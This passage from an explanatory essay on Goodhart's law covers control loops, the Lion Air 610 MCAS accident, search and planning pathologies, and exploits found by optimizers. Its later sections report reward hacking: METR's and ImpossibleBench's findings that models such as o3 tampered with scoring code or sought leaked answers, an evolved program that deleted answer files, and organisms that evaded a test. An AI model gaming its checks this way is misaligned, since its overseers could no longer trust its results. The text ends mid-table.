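The limit on the gain is 2 without a delay, 1 with a delay of one adjustment and 0.28 with a delay of five. A gain of 0.5 is safe in the first two cases. In the third, the controller keeps heating for several adjustments after the room has passed the target, then cools for too long, and the swings get larger each time. Lowering the gain fixes this, but with the sensor that reads backwards it only slows the runaway.

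### Set points and maximization

A thermostat set to 20 degrees stops adding heat when the reading reaches 20. A device that maximized the reading would run the heater at full power until a physical limit, such as the heater's maximum output or a melted sensor, stopped the reading from rising. Most of the optimizers in earlier sections were also maximizers, since a higher proxy score was always better.

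Maximizers and controllers are vulnerable to different measurement errors. A constant offset doesn't change what a maximizer chooses, because whatever maximizes x + 2 also maximizes x, but it makes a thermostat miss its target. Errors at extreme values can ruin a maximizer's choice, but they seldom affect a controller whose target is an ordinary reading.

Theorems about heavy-tailed errors are therefore mostly about maximization. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the earlier assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect if both the goal and the error have light tails. They also give an example in which overoptimization occurs when the goal has a light tail and the error a heavy one. Neither result is a reason to worry about a thermostat set to 20, because its reading is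 far from the tail.

A selector can have a set point too. In the earlier example, where a few dangerous rocket designs scored 10 and sound designs clustered around 0, choosing the highest score out of 1,000 almost always selected a dangerous design. Choosing the score closest to 2 would almost always select a sound one. But a set point of 10 would select a dangerous design, so a set point protects against this only if it is within the ordinary range of scores.

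This protection can also lower the true value of the chosen design. When the true value and the error were both normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs had an average true value of 2.29. The design with a score closest to 2 would average about 1.

Holding a reading at 20 is mathematically the same as maximizing a score that peaks at 20 and falls on either side, so holding a reading steady differs from maximizing it in the shape of the proxy. A sufficiently capable maximizer of that score might still go to great lengths to make sure the reading is 20, like the hypothetical AI that builds a Dyson sphere to check on a coin. A thermostat doesn't do this because it reacts only to the current gap between the reading and 20.

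### Lion Air flight 610

Whether a limited error is harmless depends on what the controller steers. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transportation safety committee, states that the plane's left angle-of-attack sensor had a bias of 21 degrees.

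The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a wing loses lift if the angle is too large. An engineer had installed the sensor the day before without detecting the bias. The left and right sensor readings differed by about 21 degrees throughout the flight.

The plane had a software function called MCAS, which operated when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, and when the reading exceeded a threshold, it moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on their control yokes, but this also reset it, and if the reading was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

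MCAS responded to a threshold rather than a set point, but the offset had a similar effect. At one point early in the flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees while the right one read −3. With that offset, the left reading would fall to 10 only if the true angle were about −11, at which the wings would push the plane downward. Unlike a room 2 degrees below its target, a plane near the ground can't safely stay 21 degrees below a normal angle of attack.

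In the last six and a half minutes, the flight recorder registered at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up corrections by the pilots. The captain mostly returned the stabilizer to above 5 units, on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter than the automatic commands. Each command started from where the last correction had left the stabilizer, so the shortfalls added up. In less than a minute, the stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force as the plane went into its final dive.

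Another crew had flown the same plane to Jakarta the previous evening with the same faulty sensor. They also faced repeated nose-down commands, but the captain cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. When he restored the power while working through a checklist, the nose dropped again, so he cut the power again. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely after a flight of about an hour and a half. The sensor still caused a false stall warning and incorrect airspeed and altitude readings, but it no longer moved the stabilizer.

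The sensor was only part of the explanation. KNKT's report contains 89 findings and does not single out one cause (Bellamy, 2019). During development, Boeing judged repeated activations no worse than a single one because it assumed pilots would fully reverse each command. Its simulator tests of the hazard covered a stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees but not the low-speed maximum of 2.5 degrees. The flight manual and pilot training did not mention MCAS.

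AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that KNKT also criticized the reliance on a single sensor. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the error before takeoff, since their readings already differed by 21 degrees as the plane accelerated along the runway. Boeing had intended every plane to alert pilots to such a disagreement, but the software provided the alert only to airlines that had bought an optional display, and Lion Air had not bought it.

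The accident is not a clear case of Goodhart's law, because optimization did not break the link between proxy and goal. The reading was as wrong before MCAS acted on it as it was afterward, but MCAS made the error far more dangerous by acting on it repeatedly.

### Friedman's thermostat

Control can also make a statistical relationship disappear without doing any harm. The podcast Macro Musings discusses "Milton Friedman's thermostat", an analogy used by the economist Nick Rowe, which compares a good central bank to a good thermostat. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Control and Correlation* (2022) describes a driver, Frank, who uses the gas pedal and brake to stay at exactly 35 miles per hour on a hilly road.

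Suppose the car's speed is

speed = 35 + g − h − w,

where g is the speed that the pedal adds, h is the speed that the hill takes away, and w is the effect of gusts of wind that Frank can't anticipate. If Frank adjusts perfectly to the hills, g always equals h and the speed is 35 − w. Washington Monthly spells out the consequence, which is that the pedal and the speed have zero correlation, and so do the hills and the speed. Somebody who had only the records of the trip might conclude that the gas pedal doesn't work.

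Imperfect control can be even more misleading. Suppose the effects on speed have a standard deviation of 10 miles per hour for hills and 1 for wind, and a lazier driver compensates for only half of each hill. The correlation between pedal and speed is then −0.98, as though pressing the pedal slowed the car down. But for both drivers, pressing the pedal harder at any moment would make the car go faster.

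Goodhart's original sentence, about patterns that break down once somebody uses them "for control purposes", describes this effect well. If the pattern is the correlation between the pedal and the speed, its disappearance is a sign that the driver is controlling the speed well.

The correlation between a proxy and its goal can collapse just as harmlessly. Suppose a room's uncontrolled temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the sensor has a slowly changing error with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The reading and the temperature then have a correlation of 0.995. If an integral controller holds the reading at 20, the standard deviation of the room's temperature falls to 0.5 degrees, all of it due to the sensor's error. The correlation vanishes because the reading no longer varies, but the sensor is as accurate as before and the room is ten times steadier. The correlation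 among the top candidates in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's normal case falls for a similar reason, since their scores are close together.

The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* uses the thermostat to criticize the popular version of the law. A thermostat makes temperature a target, but temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. According to the essay, Goodhart was concerned with proxies for internal states that nobody can directly observe in a complex system. The money supply had seemed to have a fairly stable relationship with prices and economic activity, but the relationship broke down when policymakers targeted the money supply to try to influence prices and activity.

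That history suggests Goodhart had a real policy failure in mind, although his sentence also applies to Friedman's thermostat. A vanished correlation can't show which of the two has occurred. To find out, one can measure whether the outcome is still close to its target, or deliberately change the instrument and see whether the outcome responds.

### Does a controller have a proxy?

In a follow-up to their essays on selection and control, David Manheim and Abram Demski discussed whether Goodhart's law applies to controllers. Manheim began by noting that a controller can learn about a state only by putting the real system in it, and often can't return the system to its earlier state. By contrast, engineers who test rocket designs have almost no lasting effect on the world. For the same reason, people often expect an AI that only answers questions to be safer than one that acts, though Manheim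 warned that this is less reassuring if the AI is powerful and people rely on its answers.

Manheim thought that regressional and extremal failures were worse in selection than in control. A company that selected routes by fuel consumption might pick a slingshot around the sun that would kill the astronauts, and one that selected designs by a similar measure might build a rocket that nobody could fit inside. A guidance system has fewer opportunities for such mistakes because its designers have already given it a narrow goal.

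He considered causal failures more critical in control than in selection. An action can change the system irreversibly, leaving the controller with a model that no longer applies. Selection can fail this way too, for example if a company tests so many rockets that the debris endangers later tests. But such side effects are less common when the tests barely affect the rest of the world.

The thermostat examples only partly support Manheim. The vent is a causal failure, and the delay is arguably another, since the controller's own actions make the reading outdated. But a sensor that sticks outside its normal range is an extremal failure. A controller with an ordinary set point seldom enters such a range by itself, though a storm or an operator's mistake can push it there, and it then has no other candidate to switch to. Extremal failures may therefore be rarer in control but harder to undo.

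Demski's objection was more basic. He tentatively proposed applying Goodhart's law only to selection, with causal failures as a possible exception. A selector gets direct feedback from some function, so one can compare that function with what the designer wanted. An observer of a controller sees only that it steers the world toward certain states, and infers from this what it is trying to do. Demski asked where one would then find a true goal and a proxy to compare.

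A controller might contain an explicit utility function that differs from its builder's purpose. Demski was inclined to call this plain misspecification. He also couldn't think why a controller would contain such a function except to choose among plans, in which case Goodhart's law would apply to the selection inside the controller. He thought the same about errors in a controller's model of the world, including causal errors.

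Demski found reinforcement learning a harder case, because the system clearly responds to a particular signal, the reward. It can therefore fail by wireheading, which means taking control of the signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. He had never felt comfortable assigning wireheading to any of the four types of failure, and he wondered whether the distinction between selection and control was the reason.

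Manheim agreed that Goodhart's law works differently in control, but he still thought the connections were worth noting, especially for wireheading and causal failures. Demski then withdrew his claim that the four categories should not apply to controllers, and said only that applying them was more complicated. In selection, the process has access to the proxy but not to the true value, whereas wireheading makes sense only if the system has partial access to the true value and cuts that connection. Both men described their views as tentative.

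Demski's retreat seems justified, because the thermostat has an obvious proxy. The designer wants the room at 20 degrees, but the device acts on a sensor reading that can differ from the room's temperature. Neither fact requires the thermostat to have beliefs or intentions.

His doubt is more convincing for the tangled device he imagined earlier, in which no single part represents the target. Even so, if someone warms that device's sensor by 2 degrees and the room settles 2 degrees cooler, the device is controlling the sensor's reading, whether or not any part of it stores the number 20. This test is much harder to run on a system with thousands of inputs and actions, because nobody may know which quantity to disturb.

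## Planning with a model before acting

A planner acts on predictions, unlike a thermostat, which reacts to temperatures that have already occurred. Before launch, the rocket company's planning program proposes routes, uses a simulator to predict what would happen on each one, scores the predictions with the proxy and outputs the route with the highest score. The simulator is a world model, a program that predicts the results of actions.

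The proxy therefore scores predicted outcomes instead of real ones. If a plan would really lead to outcome s, but the world model predicts ŝ, the plan's score is

U(ŝ) = V(s) + [U(s) − V(s)] + [U(ŝ) − U(s)].

The first bracket is the proxy error, the amount by which the proxy overrates what would really happen. The second is the model error, the amount that a wrong prediction adds to the score. The planner has access only to the total, so it favors both good plans and plans for which either error is large and positive.

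Suppose the true value and the two errors vary independently across plans, and each follows a standard normal distribution. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average score of 5.61, to which the true value and the two errors contribute 1.87 each. With a perfect simulator, the highest-scoring plan's true value would average 2.29, as in the earlier example with a single error.

Proxy error can be large even when people rate the plans directly. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues had 126 people answer 300 multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models. They compared the plans people preferred with the plans that led to correct answers, and concluded that training models on such preferences is misaligned with what helps users.

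Model error tends to grow with the length of the plan. If each simulated step adds an independent error of the same size, the total error after 100 steps has ten times the spread of the error after one step. The number of possible plans also grows with length. With three options at each step, there are three one-step plans and 59,049 ten-step plans.

### A deeper search that finds a worse route

Suppose the proxy is the fuel left on arrival, in tons. The true value equals the proxy if the crew arrives healthy and is −100 otherwise. The simulator leaves out the drag of the upper atmosphere, and the planner checks every route with up to a given number of maneuvers.

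| Maneuvers allowed | Best route found | Predicted fuel | Actual fuel | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct climb | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Climb, then coast | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| 3 | Skim the upper atmosphere | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Swing close to the sun | 30 | 30 | −100 |

The predicted score can't fall as the search gets deeper, because a search with four maneuvers also covers every route with fewer. The true value rises at first and then falls sharply. The third route fails because the simulator overestimates the fuel by 18 tons. On the fourth, the simulator predicts the fuel exactly, but the proxy omits the crew's health.

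The search would select the coasting route only if the company fixed both the proxy and the simulator. If it corrected the simulator's drag but kept the proxy, a search with up to four maneuvers would still select the sun. If it replaced the proxy with the true goal but kept the faulty simulator, the search would select the upper atmosphere instead.

As Demski noted in *Selection vs Control*, one can judge such a planner by its model or by the world, and the two judgments differ here. The planner improves with each extra maneuver according to the table's predicted column, but the last column shows that the company should have stopped at two.

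### Searching in a map and in the territory

In 2021 another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, proposed a closely related contrast between search in a map and search in the territory. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. They could search in the territory by comparing the rocks on a balance one at a time and keeping the best so far. Or they could search in a map by first weighing every rock, entering the weights in a spreadsheet and searching it for the best entry. Both searches can follow the same steps, but the first examines the rocks themselves and the second examines a record of their weights.

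A map takes effort to make, but people can make it before they know what they will need it for and then use it many times. A street map is well worth making if a whole city will use it, but hardly worth the effort for one trip. Searching the territory directly requires fewer assumptions. Comparing rocks on a balance only requires the balance to work, whereas recording their weights in a spreadsheet also requires that the scale stays calibrated, the entries are correct and the searcher can find the right rock again afterward.

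Model error comes from these extra assumptions. If the reference weight is 50 kilograms and somebody has typed 49.9 for a rock that weighs 30, the search will choose that rock unless another entry lies between 49.9 and 50. A reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that a spreadsheet of weights is useless for finding the most beautiful rock. Likewise, if a planner's world model leaves out something the designer cares about, any proxy computed from the model's predictions will leave it out too.

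Some readers doubted the contrast, arguing that a map is also a physical object and the only difference is where the information is stored. Manheim added that most real optimization alternates between the two and that the resources each trial takes also matter. Both points are fair, but where the search happens still determines when an error does harm. Examining the route past the sun on a map puts no one at risk until the crew takes that route.

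### More search with the same proxy

In some tasks, such as writing a sentence word by word or playing a board game, a program can compute the result of each step exactly. Experiments on these tasks therefore show what stronger search does when the only error is in the proxy.

Machine translation is an extreme case. A translation model gives each possible translation a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, and this probability is the usual proxy for quality. Checking every translation is impossible, so programs normally use beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the most probable partial translations after each word, for example the top ten.

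In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to search exactly for a model's most probable translation. Each extra word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program can abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the most probable complete one found so far. They tested it on translating 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation. Greedy search keeps only one partial translation.

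| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 kept | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

A little more search improved the translations, but exact search made them much worse because, for more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation contained no words. The decline started well before the search was exact. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that BLEU peaked when the search kept ten partial translations, then fell as it kept more because the output became too short.

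An empty translation can be more probable than a good one. Suppose a good translation has 20 words, each with a probability of 0.6, so its total probability is about 0.00004. If the model gives a probability of 0.0001 to stopping before the first word, the empty translation is more than twice as probable, even though all nonempty translations together have a probability of 99.99%. The gap widens as the good translation gets longer, and in the experiment, the empty translation nearly always had the highest probability for sentences of more than 40 tokens.

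When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, exact search still chose many that were only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing the log-probability by the length worked much better. On the roughly half of the test set where they could compare the methods, it raised exact search's BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4, just below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Exact search also scored 37.0 when they held each translation to the length that beam search had chosen. This suggests that nearly all the damage came from a single flaw, the preference for short outputs, and that stronger search added little even without that flaw.

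### Looking further ahead in games

A game program typically looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backward, assuming that each player chooses their best move. This procedure is called minimax. The estimates are a proxy for whether a position is won or lost, and people long assumed that looking further ahead would give better moves.

In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) tested this with an invented game. Two players take turns cutting a board into strips and discarding all but one, until a single square remains and its value decides the winner. The program rates a position by the share of remaining squares that favor it. In one version, the squares have independent random values. In the other, positions that follow from the same earlier position tend to be similarly strong, as in chess.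 The table shows how often the program chose a winning move over a losing one in games of seven moves with five options each, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Moves searched ahead | Independent squares | Related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

With independent squares, searching deeper made the choices worse until the search came within one move of the end of the game, when they became perfect. With only two options per turn, deeper search helped even with independent squares, from 76.2% at one move to 81.1% at five.

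*Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) credits Nau and Beal with discovering that minimax can amplify errors in the estimates. Suppose a player has five moves, all of which lose, and the program has a 10% chance of mistaking each resulting position for a win. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one move looks like a win, which would make minimax misjudge the current position too, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance of error grows with the number of moves for the same reason that a larger pool is more likely to contain an exploit. If the program is instead wrong about all five positions or none, the chance stays at 10%.

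Other features of real games can prevent this effect. Nau reports that the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed for one class of games that the effect occurs unless the estimates' error shrinks by more than half with each extra level, but that it disappears if games can end early. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, likewise removed the effect with an evaluation that recognized wins at various levels of the tree instead of only at the bottom. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005), in *Why Minimax Works*, argued that the effect is prevented if errors are less probable in the positions a deeper search reaches.

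*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) brought these explanations together. It found the effect strongest when there are many options per move, nearby positions have little in common and the estimates take only a few distinct values. The effect was not widespread in real games, though it could occur in parts of chess and in some variants of the board game Kalah. Finding a path across a map may be more vulnerable, since *Thinking Too Much* describes the effect there as a practical problem.

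Stronger search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the proxy. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) studied a method that rates a move by averaging the results of many sampled continuations. They proved that in some games more search can lead to worse choices even when every estimate is correct. The proof requires the program to spread its samples almost evenly over good and bad moves. For a search of 1,000 positions, the setting that controls this would have to be about 8,500, whereas a common textbook value is 1.4, so we can conclude little from the theorem about normally configured programs. Nguyen and Ramanujan also found the effect in experiments on a range of invented games. The effect is not an example of Goodhart's law, because it is caused by the averaging.

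### Search guided by a learned verifier

Language models can solve math problems with a similar search. The model writes several versions of the next step, a learned verifier scores the partial solutions, and the program continues only the highest-scoring ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this search with drawing the same number of complete solutions independently. It tested two 7-billion-parameter models and two kinds of verifier. One kind estimated the probability that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

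Search was better when the program produced a single solution, but independent sampling overtook it somewhere between 4 and 16 solutions in the cases described in detail. The table shows search's lead, in percentage points of coverage, with the first kind of verifier on problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct.

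| Difficulty | Lead with 1 solution | Lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 2 | 23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | 7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, absent from training | 1.2 | −32.8 |

Searches usually failed because of the verifier. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the program discarded a partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. The search cannot recover a discarded solution, and all the remaining ones are built from the few that the verifier preferred, whereas independent samples do not share a starting point in this way.

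Selection also accumulates quickly over steps. Keeping one in eight candidates applies about three bits of selection per step, or 30 bits over ten steps. Best-of-n would need about a billion complete solutions to apply as much. The comparison is rough because the verifier scores a different partial solution at each step, but it suggests why a proxy adequate for ranking 32 finished answers can become less reliable in a modest search.

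Coverage under search could fall behind that of independent sampling and still rise with more solutions. A second test gives better evidence of overoptimization. Yu and colleagues kept eight partial solutions at each step and increased only the number of candidates they chose from. Coverage did not improve, and in some cases it fell. But higher coverage helps only if somebody can recognize a correct answer among the 32. A student without an answer key would have to pick one, perhaps with the same verifier, so the results do not show that independent sampling would give that student better answers.

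### Errors in a learned simulator

*World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, contains the best-known early example of a search exploiting model error. They trained a neural network to simulate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters, then trained agents inside the simulation. Some agents found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. When the simulation was at its most predictable, agents survived about 2,000 time steps inside it but only about 200 in the real game.

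The score was survival time in both the simulated and the real game, so the proxy did not cause the problem. Adding randomness to the simulator's predictions made its flaws harder to exploit, and with a moderate amount, agents survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game. Too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber were searching for a policy instead of planning a single game, so an agent that found an exploit would use it in every game it played.

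### When replanning corrects the error

A planner can take only the first step of its plan, observe the result and plan again from there, which puts the search inside a feedback loop. Suppose the rocket drifts sideways by one kilometer per hour and the simulator leaves out this drift. After 100 hours on a fixed plan, the rocket misses its target by 100 kilometers. If the guidance computer measures the position and replans every hour, it corrects the accumulated drift each time, and the final miss is about one kilometer.

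Measuring the position corrects the planner's starting point, but it doesn't correct the model. Suppose a delivery robot's map marks five blocked corridors as open, and routes through them look shorter than any route that works. If the robot updates only its own position, it may return to the same blocked corridor indefinitely. If it also marks the corridor as blocked, it will try another route, and it will find one that works after at most five failures, or ten minutes if each failure takes two.

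The rocket that skims the atmosphere may have no second attempt, because the drag becomes measurable only once the rocket is in the air, and by then it may lack the fuel to climb out. Replanning helps only if, after the first visible sign of an error, the system has time to notice the sign, find another plan and carry it out while that plan can still succeed. A company can gain time by testing the doubtful step first, for example by sending an uncrewed probe through the upper atmosphere.

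Proxy errors give no such sign. On the route past the sun, the position and fuel match the predictions every hour, so each new plan matches the old one. To detect the error, somebody would have to measure something closer to the true goal, such as the radiation or the crew's health. Accurate predictions can even make people trust the plan more as the danger grows.

### Should an agent search for highly rated plans?

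In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against building agents that aim to find plans an evaluator rates highly. Suppose a company wants an AI that makes diamonds. One part proposes plans, and another estimates how many diamonds each would produce. If the first part aims only for a high estimate, its best plan is one that makes the evaluator return an absurdly large number, whether or not the plan produces any diamonds. The agent needn't tamper with any equipment, because the evaluator can be a mathematical function applied to descriptions of plans. Turner thought that such plans almost certainly exist when an agent has a wide choice of actions over many steps, and that no evaluator people can build would rate every plan correctly.

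He allowed for trivial exceptions. An evaluator that gives 1 to a single plan its designers wrote out and 0 to everything else is safe, but it can't find a plan they haven't thought of.

Turner's alternative was an agent that cares about diamonds instead of ratings. He compared a child who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard with a child who wants to work hard. As the first child gets cleverer, he has more and more reason to look for ways to raise her rating without working, which the second child has no reason to do. In a follow-up, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner argued that an agent's values direct its search rather than being what it maximizes, so they don't have to withstand every possible input. An agent that could think about its own thinking would also avoid plans that fool its values, since being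 fooled would leave it with fewer diamonds.

One critic replied that this moves the difficulty to the process that instills the values. If designers accidentally reward an agent for pictures of diamonds, it may come to value pictures, and it will then plan very effectively to get them. A child could similarly learn to value difficult courses and enroll in harder and harder ones as his grades fall. The critic also thought that comparing two or three plans is no safer in itself than comparing millions, because it matters how the agent arrived at them.

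In one of the critic's examples, an agent that does value diamonds looks for cheaper ways to make them. Some methods leave impurities, so the agent has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for savings will tend to find methods whose stones count only because of errors in its concept of a diamond. Turner answered that such an agent may come across these errors but wants to avoid them, whereas an agent that aims at ratings seeks them out.

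Another commenter thought that planning against a learned evaluator is unavoidable when there is no good behavior to copy and too little real experience to learn from. They also thought Go programs show that explicit optimization can be safe, but Go is a favorable case because the rules determine who has won and a program can check its estimates against millions of finished games.

Turner's distinction matters most once an agent has noticed an error. An agent that aims at ratings has a reason to keep the error, while one that values diamonds has a reason to correct it. But either agent can select for an error without wanting one. The route planner chose the upper atmosphere because that route had the highest score, not because it aimed to fool its simulator.

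Considering fewer plans reduces this effect, but it can also make the chosen plan worse. In the example with two normal errors, comparing three plans instead of 1,000 reduces the average overestimate from 3.74 to 0.98, but the true value of the chosen plan also falls, from 1.87 to 0.49. A smaller search is therefore worse overall when the errors are normal and independent. It is better when the errors have heavy tails, or are larger for bad plans, so that the highest-scoring plans in a large search are worse than those in a small one.

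## Blind search and search guided by knowledge

A search that compares only three plans can still find an exploit if it has good information about which plans to try. Counting candidates therefore measures how hard a process searches, but not the quality of the information guiding the search.

A blind search gets information about the scorer only from its scores. If the rocket company's program changes designs at random and keeps whatever raises the approval score, the scores don't show why a change helped. An engineer who wanted a high score could do better. The engineer might have read the approval model's code or worked with similar models at other companies, either of which would make exploits easier to find. The engineer might also know what the company intended when it built the model. That knowledge could help find exploits too, but it would also let the engineer recognize that the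 company doesn't want those exploits.

Suppose an exploit requires five steps, each with ten options, and the score doesn't change until all five are right. There are 100,000 possible sequences, so random guessing takes 100,000 tries on average. A searcher that knows enough to guess each step correctly 80% of the time gets all five right in about one try out of three (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

| Chance of guessing each step correctly | Chance of success per try | Average number of tries |
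|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 10% (blind) | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 32 |
| 80% | 33% | 3.1 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.3 |

The first row shows a searcher with mistaken beliefs, perhaps learned from a scorer that works differently. This searcher does far worse than random guessing.

Finding one sequence in 100,000 takes 16.6 bits of selection, of which three tries supply only about 1.6 and knowledge supplies the other 15. Before the first try, the searcher's guesses have a KL divergence of 6.8 nats from random guessing (if its wrong guesses are spread evenly), more than the 5.91 nats of best-of-1,000. Sample counts therefore understate the pressure that a knowledgeable searcher applies. KL also understates it if the base policy is the knowledgeable searcher itself, because the measurement then leaves out the effect of that knowledge. A small pool gives little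 protection because the searcher produces the exploit a third of the time.

With partial credit for each correct step, a blind search would need only about 50 tries, so knowledge would be worth less.

### Exploits that blind search has found

Evolutionary algorithms are the classic example of blind search. They copy candidates with random changes, and the highest-scoring candidates produce the most copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose algorithms surprised them, often by exploiting the score.

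In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and picked up speed by falling over. In another project, an algorithm had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The algorithm made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In a third project, one evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which it and the other candidates received perfect scores.

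Robert Feldt tried to evolve a system for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied forces too large for the simulator to store, so it sometimes recorded a force of zero and scored the landing as very gentle.

Blind search could find these exploits because they were short or could be reached through small improvements. Returning an empty list takes very little code. A slightly taller creature probably falls slightly faster, so each increase in height would earn a higher score. The collection is a poor guide to how often blind search finds exploits, since Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising.

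One of the stories looks like deliberate deception. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent a population of digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time, so some passed the test and reproduced faster afterward. Random mutation and selection are enough to explain all of this, without any organism having a plan.

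### Selected exploits and predicted ones

Ofria's organisms could pass his test without predicting anything. In *Optimisation*, Douglas suggests that people often mistake selected behavior like this for behavior guided by predictions, because they tend to see intentions everywhere.

The essay also describes how people can underestimate the optimization behind a behavior because they can't see the computation that produced it. In the five-step example, if a chatbot finds the exploit on its third try, an observer sees very little searching, but the chatbot's training may have included millions of attempts at similar tasks. It may also have included documents describing such exploits.

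The distinction affects what happens when a designer repairs the scorer. If the sorting test now also checks the length of the list, an evolutionary algorithm has to find a new weakness by trial and error. A searcher that understands how tests work might think of another weakness at once, or it might predict that there is none worth looking for and solve the problem properly.

Selection may still be more dangerous than prediction in some cases. In a discussion of how AI personas might spread among users, Douglas tentatively argued that selection has advantages in adversarial settings. If people learned to screen out AIs with malicious intentions, selection could still favor AIs with sincere beliefs that happened to spread well. Similarly, a check for deliberate exploits would miss exploits that arose by accident.

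### Models with knowledge of scorers

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes some of the best-documented cases of guided search. METR tests how well AI models do software and research tasks, and it found that several recent models had raised their scores by tampering with the scoring code or obtaining the answer the scorer checked against.

OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggested this was because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to consider bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 worked on them with different supporting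 software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two existing sets of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model can pass such a task only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Hiding the tests in the more complex set reduced cheating to almost zero. It also made the models do worse on the original, solvable tasks, because knowing the tests had helped them write correct programs.

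Knowledge of similar scorers can lead a model to look for exploits that don't exist. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects. Researchers often build such tasks from problems that programmers have already fixed, and a carelessly prepared copy of the project can still contain the fix. Gui removed every trace of the fixes and cut off internet access. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled and mostly on the hardest problems.

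Gui regards this as a shortcut that the models learned in training environments with leaked answers, not as a sign of intelligence. The explanation is plausible, since different models used similar sequences of commands where there was nothing to find. But the study examined the models' behavior, not their training. METR had seen something similar in 2025, when o3 often wrote code to read the answers to some programming problems as if it had access to them, which it did not. METR counted these runs as reward hacking but was unsure whether looking for answers that aren't there is cheating.

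### How long are GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks?

Exploits can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR summarizes ability by the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed.

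| How METR counted cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
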